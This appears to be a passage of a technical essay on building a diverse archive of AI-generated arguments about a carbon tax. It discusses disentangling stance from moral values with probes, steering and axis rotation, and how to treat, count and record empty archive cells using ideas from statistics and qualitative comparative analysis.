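A judge that rates how conservative an answer sounds will mix several properties, and *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) shows how many. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the United States Congress to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate Republicans from Democrats using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scored a Republican tweet higher than a Democratic one about 94% of the time. Tam then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model completed 150 prompts about contested issues.

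In some completions, the stance changed. The completion about Medicare for All called it "more equitable and effective" when Tam pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she pushed right. In others, the stance stayed the same but the tone and sources changed. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but one quoted a Democratic politician and the other cited medical associations. A single partisan score therefore combines stance, tone and choice of sources, and would be correlated with the other axes from the start.

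The remedy is to ask the judge a narrower question. With the conclusion hidden, the judge can pick out the sentence that gives the main reason and label only the value in that sentence. Defining "strongly" by the size of the change instead of the writer's certainty also narrowed the question. Neither remedy affects what people believe or what the generator writes.

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this on opinions. The researchers replaced the left–right axis with four: equality versus markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. GPT-4o wrote left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and the researchers used these statements to find a direction for each concept inside eight small open models.

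The directions for economic equality (a left-wing idea) and authority (a right-wing one) had a correlation of 0.85 in an early layer of Llama3-8B and −0.17 in a late one. So in a judge built on a model's activations, two concepts could be almost identical or nearly unrelated, depending on the layer used. On statements from other sources, the narrower probes stayed accurate while a single left–right probe got worse. This is a good sign for narrow axes, but GPT-4o had written each training statement to express one concept on one side, and the experiment didn't test whether a probe can separate a stance from the reason given for it.

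Narrow questions also discard information. A label for the main reason omits the second reason, even when the second reason takes up nearly half the answer. Hiding the conclusion can make a reason ambiguous, since "we owe it to the mining towns" could support either side.

### Scoring a value against answers with the same stance

Another remedy keeps the definition of the axis and moves its zero point. If $v$ is an answer's score for binding values and $s$ is its stance, the adjusted score is

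$$r = v - E[v \mid s]$$

where $E[v \mid s]$ is the average score among answers with that stance. Suppose the judge scores binding values from 0 to 5, and the average is 2.0 among answers for the tax and 3.5 among answers against it. An answer that scores 3.0 then gets +1.0 if it supports the tax and −0.5 if it opposes it. The average of $r$ is zero for every stance, so $r$ has no correlation with stance.

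This removes one kind of judge error. If the judge adds half a point to every opposing answer, the average for opposing answers also rises by half a point, and $r$ stays the same. But the subtraction also removes real differences between the two sides, and the adjusted scores don't show whether it removed judge error or real differences.

The drawback is that "high" no longer means the same thing across the grid. An answer for the tax needs an original score of 3.0 to reach +1.0, and an answer against it needs 4.5. A supporting answer that scores 2.8 would count as above average, while an opposing answer that scores 3.2 would count as below average, although the second has more about duty and country. Supporting answers can also reach +3.0, but opposing ones can't exceed +1.5, so no opposing answer can fill a cell above that. On the original scale, the limits were the same for both sides.

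A further step would be to rank the answers within each stance and divide each ranking into fifths. Every stance would then have a top fifth for binding values, however little its answers discussed them. Coverage would reach 100% even if the most patriotic answer supporting the tax mentioned the country only in passing.

The averages should also come from a fixed sample, because if the program recalculated them from the archive, each new answer could move older ones into different cells. The sample needs to be large, because an average over 20 answers has a standard error of 0.22 if scores within a stance have a standard deviation of 1. For these reasons, $r$ seems more useful for choosing which answers to rewrite than as an axis. Among answers that support the tax, the one with the highest $r$ is a natural starting text for an empty loyalty cell.

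### Rotating the axes

Principal component analysis replaces correlated axes with uncorrelated ones. Let $x$ be opposition to the tax and $v$ the score for binding values, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a positive correlation $\rho$. The new axes are

$$a = \frac{x+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{x-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is half the difference between the variances of $x$ and $v$, which is zero because both variances are 1. The variance of $a$ is $1+\rho$ and that of $b$ is $1-\rho$. Whitening then divides each new axis by its standard deviation so that both have the same spread.

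Axis $a$ runs from support without binding values to opposition with them. Axis $b$ measures how much more an answer opposes the tax than it appeals to binding values, comparing the two in standard deviations. This difference is hard to name and even harder to request from a writer. For example, one answer might be one standard deviation more opposed than average and have an average binding score, while another has an average stance and a binding score one standard deviation below average. Both score 0.71 on $b$, but few readers would see what they have in common.

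Whitening also magnifies the judge's errors. At a correlation of 0.6, $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.63, so whitening multiplies both $b$ and its errors by 1.6. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 3.2.

Rotation can even add impossible cells. If $x$ and $v$ have ranges of equal length, the possible answers form a square. After the rotation, the square stands on one corner, and a grid drawn around it has twice its area, so half of the new grid can't contain any answers. Rotation also requires numerical values, so the program would have to score every answer on all five foundations instead of choosing one.

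Nobody appears to have tested rotated axes on opinions. The nearest evidence comes from images. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 4,260 models, most of which had to discover the separate factors in a set of pictures using methods that favour independent axes. The researchers correlated two of the factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, these models typically found two axes that each mixed the two factors, one along the line of the correlation and one across it.

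The correlated pair scored 0.38 on a measure of how hard two factors are to separate, and a typical other pair scored 0.09. Träuble and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model with independent axes can fit correlated data perfectly only if its axes mix the factors. So if a program learned independent axes from a collection of answers, the independence would not be evidence that one axis is stance and another is value.

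A simple regression using 100 labelled images corrected much of the problem, reducing the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, the score fell only slightly further, to 0.15. But the regression can fail when a factor's values have no natural order, as with the five moral foundations.

### Dividing only the occupied region

One could also draw cells only where answers exist. The method people might reach for is CVT-MAP-Elites, which Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, designed for a different problem. In an ordinary grid, each new axis multiplies the number of cells. Five levels on each of three axes make 125 cells, and on ten axes they make nearly 9.8 million. CVT-MAP-Elites lets the user fix the number of cells instead. It works like this:

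1. Scatter a large number of points evenly over the full range of every axis.
2. Group the points into as many clusters as there should be cells, and keep the centre of each cluster.
3. Put each new solution in the cell with the nearest centre, where it competes with the one already there.

Vassiliades and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to get through a maze or walk on six legs. The points in the first step cover the full range, so the cells also cover it, including any corner that no solution can reach.

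The user would have to supply the positions of real answers, instead of evenly scattered points, to divide only the occupied region. The centres would then cluster where answers are common, so care-based support might get several cells while the rare kinds of support share one. Keeping only one answer from each small neighbourhood before placing the centres should reduce this imbalance. The program also needs a distance between any two answers, so someone has to decide whether care is as far from loyalty as "for" is from "against".

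The resulting map has no gaps because combinations missing from the sample get no cells. If the sample contains no loyalty-based support and such an answer turns up later, the program puts it in the nearest cell, probably one for care-based support. The program then discards it unless it scores higher than the care-based answer already there, which the program may have improved many times. A grid of 75 cells has no scaling problem for this method to solve, so using it would add this risk for little benefit.

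Learning from the archive's contents has the same limit. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2020) trained a neural network on the solutions in a MAP-Elites archive and used it to produce new ones. The network was good at improving known kinds of solution but could only represent kinds already in its training data, so the method also used ordinary random mutation to find new kinds. The network learned how to encode solutions rather than which axes to sort them by, but changing the axes can't supply a missing answer either.

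### Balanced and counterfactual examples

If the judge causes the correlation, a balanced set of examples can reveal it. Suppose loyalty is the main reason in 10% of answers opposing the tax and 5% of those supporting it. If the judge detects 90% of the opposing loyalty answers but only 40% of the supporting ones, and never labels another value as loyalty, it will find loyalty in 9% of opposing answers and 2% of supporting ones. A real ratio of two to one will then appear to be 4.5 to one.

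Testing the judge on equal numbers of known loyalty answers from each side would show how often it recognizes loyalty on each side. Dividing by these rates recovers the true shares but doesn't identify the answers it misplaced. Identifying those requires a better judge, perhaps one given matched pairs of arguments that appeal to the same value and differ only in stance. Träuble and colleagues found that training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly, even with correlated data. It is unknown whether pairs of arguments would work as well, and someone would first have to write the rare argument in each pair.

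*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decorrelate the axes in a generator without writing the missing texts. Its method, MAGIC, represents a news sentence as the sum of two vectors, one for topic and one for sentiment. If cheerful sentences about world affairs are scarce, MAGIC adds the topic vector of a gloomy sentence about world affairs to the sentiment vector of a cheerful sentence. MAGIC uses this sum in place of a missing text when it trains the components that steer a small language model, which itself stays unchanged.

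MAGIC was tested on news in which 70% of the sentences about each topic were negative and 30% positive. Its texts scored 92.6%, averaged over sentiment, topic and the absence of toxic language, compared with 92.9% with balanced data. The best competing method dropped from 92.2% with balanced data to 86.2%.

Much of MAGIC's advantage came from simply sampling the rarer combinations more often, which contributed about as much as the counterfactual vectors did. MAGIC scored 90.5% without the vectors and 88.5% without either. ChatGPT, without any of this training, scored 92.5% and wrote more fluent text by the usual automatic measure. The case for MAGIC is therefore weak for anyone who can use a large model.

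MAGIC is also untested on stance and moral values. A 7:3 imbalance is mild compared with an archive where perhaps one supporting answer in fifty appeals to loyalty. Even sentiment and topic did not separate cleanly. Texts about world affairs matched their topic 90.7% of the time with their original sentiment vectors, but only 74.9% with vectors from business news. MAGIC also needs a lot of training data and a classifier to label the sentiment of the news. If a classifier for moral values confused loyalty with opposition, the generator would learn the same confusion.

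### Loyalty without conservatism inside a model

More recently, researchers have looked for directions inside a model that correspond to political or moral concepts. If loyalty had its own direction, they could strengthen it while the model generates an argument for the tax, without changing the argument's stance.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) in small models without post-training. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the foundations are distinct in these models but share a moral component. The foundations didn't divide into binding and other foundations, although with only six the test could not have produced a significant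 result.

Removing an overlap of that size is mathematically simple. If $u$ is the loyalty direction and $p$ is an unwanted one, both of length 1 and with cosine similarity $c$, then $u - cp$ has no component along $p$. Its length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 0.97 when $c$ is 0.26, so the loyalty direction loses only about 3% of its length.

Directions that are separable inside a model can still have correlated effects on its answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found separable directions for the five moral foundations in 14 models, though loyalty was the least distinct in the versions without post-training. Steering along a foundation's direction changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as intended. It also changed their answers to a question about political ideology, where the binding foundations were associated with conservatism,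 as they are in people.

Removing the partisan direction doesn't solve this either. After Tam deleted it from one layer, the model still completed the prompt about Medicare for All with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". The model may represent politics in more than one direction, or later layers may rebuild the deleted one.

Steering can also damage the text. In Tam's experiment it produced invented quotations attributed to real politicians, and Hu and colleagues got less coherent sentences when they steered harder. Archive builders would have to check every steered answer for both faults.

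The entanglement also appears when a model is only given instructions. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a moral profile that either endorsed or rejected a value. The models then took the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to 10. The table shows the average difference in scores between endorsing and rejecting each value.

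| Value | Economic axis (positive = right) | Social axis (positive = authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |

The binding values mostly moved the models on the social axis. Care and fairness had the larger effect on economic questions, and a carbon tax is partly an economic question. A generator might therefore drift more when asked to oppose the tax out of care than to support it out of loyalty, even though many conservatives put care first.

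The figures probably exaggerate the problem. Part of each difference comes from telling a model to reject a value, which an archive never needs to do. The models could also choose their positions, whereas a request for a cell specifies the stance.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues asked the models to act as a strategist appealing to a voter who valued authority, the shift on the social axis grew from 6.80 to 9.28. A request for an archive should therefore state the reason the answer should give, without describing the kind of person who might like it. This takes no extra work, and the persona experiments also support it.

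### Merging or dropping an axis

Dropping tone would reduce the carbon-tax grid to 25 cells and remove the need to settle whether tone depends on stance, but it wouldn't make the answers more varied. All the supporting answers could be measured and all the opposing ones indignant, and the coverage figure wouldn't reflect this.

Merging levels is less drastic. If loyalty, authority and purity became a single "binding" level, the grid would have 45 cells. People's scores on the three are strongly correlated, and a judge may struggle to tell them apart, which supports merging them. But one good answer that supports the tax as a way of keeping a treaty would then fill the cell for measured, binding support, and the grid would no longer show that the archive had no patriotic case for the tax.

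Merging stance with value would be worse. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height, which correlate so closely that a program might record both as "size". A tall person with small feet would then count as medium. Similarly, if stance and value were merged into a single left-to-right axis, a supporter of the tax who appeals to loyalty would fall in the same middle cell as someone with no firm view.

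## Should empty cells be pruned, kept as findings or filled?

When a cell is still empty after a search, the archive's builders can delete it from the grid, keep it as a finding, or keep trying to fill it. Each policy suits some causes of emptiness and is harmful for others. Nobody appears to have compared the three on answers to a contested question, but statisticians, social scientists and planners have long had to decide what an empty cell means, and some of their rules apply here.

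### What pruning saves

Deleting impossible cells saves work if the program requests specific cells. If it makes 60 attempts at each of 75 cells, and ten of the cells are impossible, it uses 600 of its 4,500 attempts on texts that can't exist. The plain MAP-Elites loop doesn't waste attempts this way, because it starts each one from a stored answer and never requests a cell.

However, impossible cells can distort any program's scores. Mouret and Clune account for this with a measure called global reliability. For each cell, they divide the quality a run achieved by the best quality achieved there by any run of any algorithm, and average the results. A cell counts as zero if this run left it empty but another run filled it. They exclude cells that no run filled, partly to avoid dividing by zero and partly because an algorithm shouldn't be penalized for a cell that may be impossible to fill.

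Suppose a run matches the best known answer in 48 cells and misses ten that other runs filled. Its reliability is 48/58, or 0.83. The average excludes the 17 cells that no run filled, but some of these may be empty because all the runs share a weakness, not because they are impossible to fill. Pooled coverage has the same problem. If people wrote good answers for six of the 17 cells, the average would include those six and the run's reliability would fall to 48/64, or 0.75.

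Letting a program prune the cells it failed to fill is riskier still. Mouret and Clune's separate measure, precision, averages only over the cells that a run filled, so a run that filled only the 20 easiest cells could get a perfect score. Precision measures how far to trust the answers a run returned. If a program deletes its unfilled cells before calculating its reliability, the figure it reports is its precision.

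### What a gap can show

Mouret and Clune built their maps to show which combinations of properties are possible and how each one affects performance. A blank area can be as informative for that purpose as a full one. If an archive's builders delete a blank row for loyalty-based support, they also delete the evidence that their generator can't write such answers, or that their judge can't recognise them.

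Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, makes a similar argument about planning. In general morphological analysis, a working group lists the factors in a problem and several possible values for each, then looks for consistent combinations. One group, working for an Asian education ministry, included moral values among the things schools might assess in students. Ritchey advises against deleting a dubious value like this at the start. If no acceptable purpose for it turns up, the model should show that. He compares leaving it out to suppressing negative results in medicine.

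But a negative result in medicine comes from testing a drug on patients, while an empty cell may just mean that the search was short. *Zero Cells* (Junker, 2007), a set of statistics lecture notes, gives the example of a quiz with ten true-or-false questions, which has 1,024 possible sets of answers. A class of 300 must leave at least 724 of them empty, which doesn't show that no student could ever give those answers.

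A gap in an archive counts as a finding only after someone has tested its cause. Publishing it as one before then could do harm, because readers who saw "no loyalty-based support" among an archive's results on a tax could easily take it as a fact about the tax's supporters.

### Rare views and the people who hold them

The main reason to fill empty cells is that real people hold unusual combinations of views. In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans with a political label held at least one belief typical of the other side. If a model's training examples appealed to loyalty only when opposing the carbon tax, the model might learn that patriots oppose it. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have measured the effect for stance and moral values.

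Transport research shows that rare combinations can together make up a large share of a population. Planners simulate traffic with synthetic populations, which are invented residents with realistic combinations of attributes. They usually start from a travel survey, which misses many combinations. In a test described in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025), a sample contained 30,820 of the 264,005 combinations in the population data, or 11.67%. The combinations it missed were on average only about a tenth as common as those it contained, but together they accounted for 43.65% of the records.

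The same proportions wouldn't hold for the carbon tax. The population data had over 3,000 times as many combinations as a grid of 75 cells, and any sample misses more combinations when the division is finer. The attributes were also demographic, not opinions. Still, the example shows why the rarity of each cell is a poor reason to leave all the rare cells empty.

Filling every cell can make rare combinations look common. In a grid with five values, loyalty gets a fifth of the supporting cells even if only one supporting answer in fifty appeals to it. Someone browsing the archive might conclude that supporters divide evenly among the five values. The builders can prevent this by labelling each cell with an estimate of how common the combination is, where they have one. This is better than leaving the rare answer out, because readers can't see from a blank cell what a supporter who appeals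 to loyalty would have said.

Trying to fill rare cells can also produce bad answers. Kim (2022) describes this trade-off for synthetic residents in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*. A model that generates real combinations missing from the survey also tends to generate combinations that don't exist, and Kim proposes a change to the training that reduces the nonexistent combinations while preserving the real ones. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) pursues the same aim with a language model and reports substantial improvement.

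Progress in filling empty cells is easier to measure for synthetic populations than for arguments. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (2026) scores novelty by counting the valid combinations a model recovers that were missing from its training sample, which requires a full population to check against. No one has a list of every sensible argument about a carbon tax, so people have to read the new answers and judge them.

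### Two kinds of zero in statistics

Statisticians meet empty cells in contingency tables, which count how many people or things fall into each combination of categories. *Discrete Multivariate Analysis* (Bishop, Fienberg and Holland, 1975), a standard textbook, devotes a chapter to incomplete tables. The central distinction is between structural and sampling zeros. *Incomplete Tables, Separability and Collapsibility* (Andersen, 1990) defines a structural zero as a cell that we know in advance must be empty. A sampling zero, which Andersen calls a random zero, is a cell that has a positive expected count but happened to receive no observations.

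The statistics company SAS gives an example in its documentation of six squirrel monkeys that display to one another. A monkey can't be both the active and the passive party in one interaction, so the cells that pair a monkey with itself are structural zeros. The analyst removes these cells but keeps the sampling zeros. Junker adds that removing cells changes a statistical test's degrees of freedom, so the analyst has to recalculate the degrees of freedom. Similarly, a builder who deletes a cell has to recalculate coverage.

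Some models have no valid estimates when sampling zeros fall in certain cells. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2007) report in *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis* that Bishop and colleagues stressed the need to find out when this happens and worried about its effect on the choice between models. Junker warns that software often prints numbers anyway. One common fix is to drop these zeros as if they were structural, which he calls "practical but somewhat unappealing". Mouret and Clune's reliability measure does nearly the same by ignoring cells that no run has filled.

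The statistical rule of deleting a cell only if its emptiness is known in advance also works well here. A contradiction between two definitions justifies deletion, but sixty failed attempts to fill the cell don't. In statistics, a larger sample will eventually fill a sampling zero because the combination occurs in the population. A generator, however, may never write the answer, no matter how many times the program prompts it.

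The builders should also be careful about which definition of a structural zero they borrow. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) defines it as a combination that doesn't appear in the population. That makes sense for simulated residents, who are supposed to resemble real ones, but in an archive it would rule out a sound argument just because nobody had made it yet.

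Junker's own definition includes cells that the method of observation leaves blank. Suppose researchers try to catch the same animals on two occasions. They catch 34 only the first time, 43 only the second time and 11 both times. They have no count of the animals they never caught, so that cell is a structural zero, even though there may be many such animals. If the two catches are independent, the estimated number is

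$$\frac{34 \times 43}{11} \approx 133$$

If a judge never recognises loyalty in supporting answers, the cell for that combination will be empty even though such answers exist. Deleting the cell as impossible would therefore be a mistake.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many fillable cells both runs missed. If 40 cells are full in both runs, six only in the first and eight only in the second, the estimate is $6 \times 8/40 = 1.2$ cells. This will usually be too low, because a cell that is hard to fill in one run is likely to be hard to fill in the other, especially if both use the same generator. A low estimate therefore does not justify pruning the empty cells, though a high one is a good reason to keep searching.

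### Consistent assumptions about missing cases

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find which combinations of conditions lead to an outcome. Researchers give each combination a row in a table and assign their cases to the rows. Glaesser (2022, *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*) notes that social cases tend to cluster in some combinations instead of spreading over all of them. Schneider and Wagemann (2012, *Limited diversity and logical remainders*) define logical remainders as the rows with too little evidence.

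Imagine a study in which every rich town with strong unions taxes carbon, no town with weak unions does, and no poor town has strong unions. A researcher who assumes nothing about how poor towns with strong unions would act can conclude only that wealth and strong unions together lead to the tax. The simpler conclusion, that strong unions are enough, requires assuming that such poor towns would also tax carbon, though none has been observed.

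Researchers can choose how many such assumptions to make. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner explains that only the most liberal of three strategies removes every redundant condition, and that its assumptions are often hard or impossible to justify. Many researchers therefore settle for an intermediate solution, which keeps some redundant conditions.

In *Potential pitfalls in the Standard Analysis procedure and suggestions for improvement*, Schneider and Wagemann (2012) add a requirement of consistency. A researcher who explains both why some towns have the tax and why others don't must not assume that the missing towns have it in one analysis and lack it in the other. Such requirements led to a revised procedure, which Schneider and Wagemann (2013) call the Enhanced Standard Analysis in *Doing Justice to Logical Remainders in QCA*. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions,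 and Limited Diversity*, Cooper and Glaesser argue that the revised procedure also has problematic consequences, so the field has not settled the matter.

Most of this method is irrelevant to an archive, which doesn't have to predict an outcome for each empty cell, but its requirement of consistency is useful. If the builders leave six loyalty cells out of the coverage total because no answer can fill them, they can't also say that a better model would fill them. Each empty cell needs one recorded status, which the builders should use in every calculation and claim.

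### Ruling out pairs

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, removes inconsistent combinations by cross-consistency assessment. A group considers two values at a time, and one impossible pair eliminates every combination that contains it. In his example of five factors for judging how well fire services are prepared for chemical accidents, the group checks 144 pairs instead of 768 full combinations. He reports that the method typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

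Checking pairs instead of cells would save little work for the carbon tax, where the three axes produce 55 pairs and 75 cells. Pairs are still a convenient way to find clashing definitions. If "strongly" meant "certain", the group could rule out all ten impossible cells by marking just two pairs: "strongly for" with "tentative" and "strongly against" with "tentative". But checking pairs would miss a contradiction that arises only from a combination of three levels.

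More useful is Ritchey's rule that every exclusion needs a type:

- **Formal** exclusions are contradictions in terms. A Swedish plan couldn't build bomb shelters only in the largest cities and give everyone in the country the same quality of shelter.
- **Empirical** exclusions depend on what people know or can do at present. Nobody can yet prevent an earthquake.
- **Normative** exclusions depend on what people consider acceptable or sensible. A fire service could buy special equipment without training anyone to use it, but Ritchey's working group thought this was bad policy.

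Ritchey insists on labelling normative exclusions clearly, and an archive should do the same. Its builders are entitled to refuse to store, for example, a purity argument that describes foreigners as a contaminant, but they should record the cell as refused rather than impossible.

Ritchey also warns against ruling out a pair because of an indirect link. Two factors can seem incompatible when each is tied to a third. For example, loyalty and support for a carbon tax may seem to clash because loyalty goes with conservatism and conservatism goes with opposition to the tax. That link depends on the writer's politics, which isn't an axis of the grid. Marking the pair as impossible would delete six cells because of a stereotype. The unusual combinations belong under Ritchey's middle mark, which is for pairs that are possible but doubtful.

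His high rate of removal shouldn't carry over to an archive, which is meant to be broad, because his clients want a manageable set of consistent options. His defence of overlapping factors applies only in part. He keeps contradictory values in a model because they can reveal real conflicts between policies, as the bomb shelters did, but a clash caused by defining "strongly" as "certain" shows only that the definition is poor.

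### Three coverage figures

How builders treat empty cells can change an archive's coverage a good deal, even if they add no answers. Suppose a search fills 48 of the 75 cells. The builders find that ten of the empty cells are impossible under their definitions, and then that six of the stored answers are strawmen.

| Stage | Answers counted | Cells counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 48 | 75 | 64.0% |
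| After removing ten impossible cells | 48 | 65 | 73.8% |
| After also rejecting six strawmen | 42 | 65 | 64.6% |

The first and last percentages are nearly equal, so they don't show that the archive lost an eighth of its texts between the two stages. The first stage has 48 answers, six of which misrepresent the position they argue for, and 27 empty cells, ten of which no answer can fill. The last stage has 42 acceptable answers and 23 empty cells, and the definitions allow an answer in every empty cell.

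The two corrections happen to cancel out. If an archive has $F$ answers in $N$ cells, removing $k$ impossible cells and rejecting $s$ answers leaves the coverage unchanged when

$$\frac{F-s}{N-k} = \frac{F}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = k\,\frac{F}{N}$$

With ten impossible cells and a coverage of 64%, the balance point is 6.4 rejected answers, and the builders rejected six.

Making only one of the corrections can also make the archive look better than it is. Removing the impossible cells but still counting the strawmen gives 73.8%, while rejecting the strawmen but keeping the impossible cells gives 56.0%. It is safer to publish the counts behind the percentage: 42 accepted answers, six cells with a rejected answer, 17 cells that the search never filled and ten impossible ones. Readers can then calculate whichever figure they need.

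### A decision for each cause

The three fields agree that the treatment of an empty cell should depend on why it is empty. The decisions in this table are inferred from that principle and from the likely causes of empty cells in an archive, and they have not been tested in practice.

| Why the cell is empty | What to do | Count it in the coverage total? |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions contradict each other | Redefine the axis if possible, otherwise prune | No, if pruned |
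| No sensible answer seems to exist | Keep the gap as a provisional finding | Yes, but also give a figure without it |
| The generator can't or won't write the answer | Fill the cell with another model or a human writer | Yes |
| The judge puts suitable answers elsewhere | Repair the judge and sort the texts again | Yes |
| Nobody has tested the cause | Leave it empty and mark it as untested | Yes |

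Redefinition comes before pruning because it can recover answers people want to give, such as a tentative case for a steep rise in the tax.

Deciding whether to count cells that seem to have no sensible answer is harder. Suppose capable writers have tried and failed to fill five of the 23 empty cells, and several independently gave the same reason. Coverage is 64.6% if those five cells count and 42/60, or 70.0%, if they don't. It is best to report both figures, because the correct one depends on whether someone will eventually think of an answer.

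To recover from a faulty judge, the builders need the texts that the program discarded. If the judge mistook support based on loyalty for support based on care, the program compared the loyalty answers with the care answers and discarded many of them. A program that saves every text can run the repaired judge over the old ones and may fill the loyalty cells without generating anything new. Text takes up little space, so saving all of it is a practical precaution.

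A pruned cell also needs a record that lets someone reopen it. Ritchey advises groups to write down their reasons during the assessment, because people soon forget or confuse them. For an archive, the record should contain:

- the definitions of the axes and the instructions to the judge that were in force at the time
- the type of exclusion, the reason for it and the person who made the decision
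- the prompts, models and number of attempts, if the decision relied on failures
- the best rejected text, with the reason for rejecting it
- the event that should reopen the cell

The condition for reopening a cell depends on the type of exclusion. A formal exclusion lapses when someone changes either of the clashing definitions. An empirical one needs review when a new generator appears or a reader submits an answer, and a normative one when the builders change their policy. The entry for tentative answers strongly in favour of the tax might read: "Formal. 'Strongly' requires certainty and 'tentative' requires doubt. Reopen if 'strongly' comes to mean the size of the change." Anyone who later changes the definition of "strongly" can search the records for that word to find every cell to restore.

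### Weighting the training examples

A developer who trains a model on the archive can change how much influence each answer has without changing the grid. The developer can show the model every cell equally often, show each cell in proportion to how many people hold its view, or show the best answers most often. These options are also untested for stance and moral values, and the best choice probably depends on the request paired with each answer.

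Equal weights are reasonable when the request specifies the cell, as in "make a patriotic case for a higher carbon tax", because the model is learning to write each kind of argument on demand and needs enough examples of the rare kinds to learn them. In the CompMCTG benchmark, models' accuracy on combinations missing from the training data fell further as more combinations were left out. This is evidence for including every combination, but not for making them all equally common.

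When the request is just "Should the government tax carbon emissions more heavily?", the model tends to learn how often to give each answer as well as how to write it. With equal weights, a fifth of its supporting answers would appeal to loyalty, even if only one supporter in fifty would give that reason. Weighting by prevalence removes this distortion but may make the rare answer so scarce that the model hardly learns it.

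A compromise is to weight each cell in proportion to $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the prevalence of the view and $\alpha$ is from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the weights match prevalence, and at $\alpha = 0$ they are equal. If care accounts for 50% of supporting answers and loyalty for 2%, care has 25 times the weight of loyalty at $\alpha = 1$ and five times at $\alpha = 0.5$. The right $\alpha$ can't be calculated, because it depends on how much the developer wants to amplify minority views.

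The archive can't supply the prevalence figures, since it holds at most one answer per cell however common a view is. They have to come from a survey that asks people for their main reason, and a small survey will miss rare reasons. To correct for these sampling zeros, Junker describes adding a small constant, such as 0.5, to every cell of a table. If none of 200 supporters gave loyalty as their main reason, adding 0.5 to each of the five values would give loyalty a share of 0.5/202.5, or about 0.25%, instead of zero. This correction is useful for weights but can't fill the archive's empty cells, because an archive can't store half an answer.

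Quality works better as an entry requirement than as a weight. Equal weights by cell would give a strawman that is alone in its cell as much influence as the best answer in the archive, so the developer has to remove strawmen first. Among the remaining answers, the judge may score unfamiliar arguments lower simply because they are unfamiliar. If common answers scored 8 on average and unusual ones 6, weighting by score would give each unusual answer 25% less influence, and weighting by the square of the score would give it 44% less. Either weighting would restore some of the correlation between stance and value that the builders had worked to remove.

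Giving a single text a large weight also repeats the same words to the model, which may teach it the wording rather than the argument. Mouret and Clune suggest storing more than one solution per cell as a possible variant of MAP-Elites. If each cell held several independently written answers, the developer could give a view more weight in training without repeating one person's phrases.
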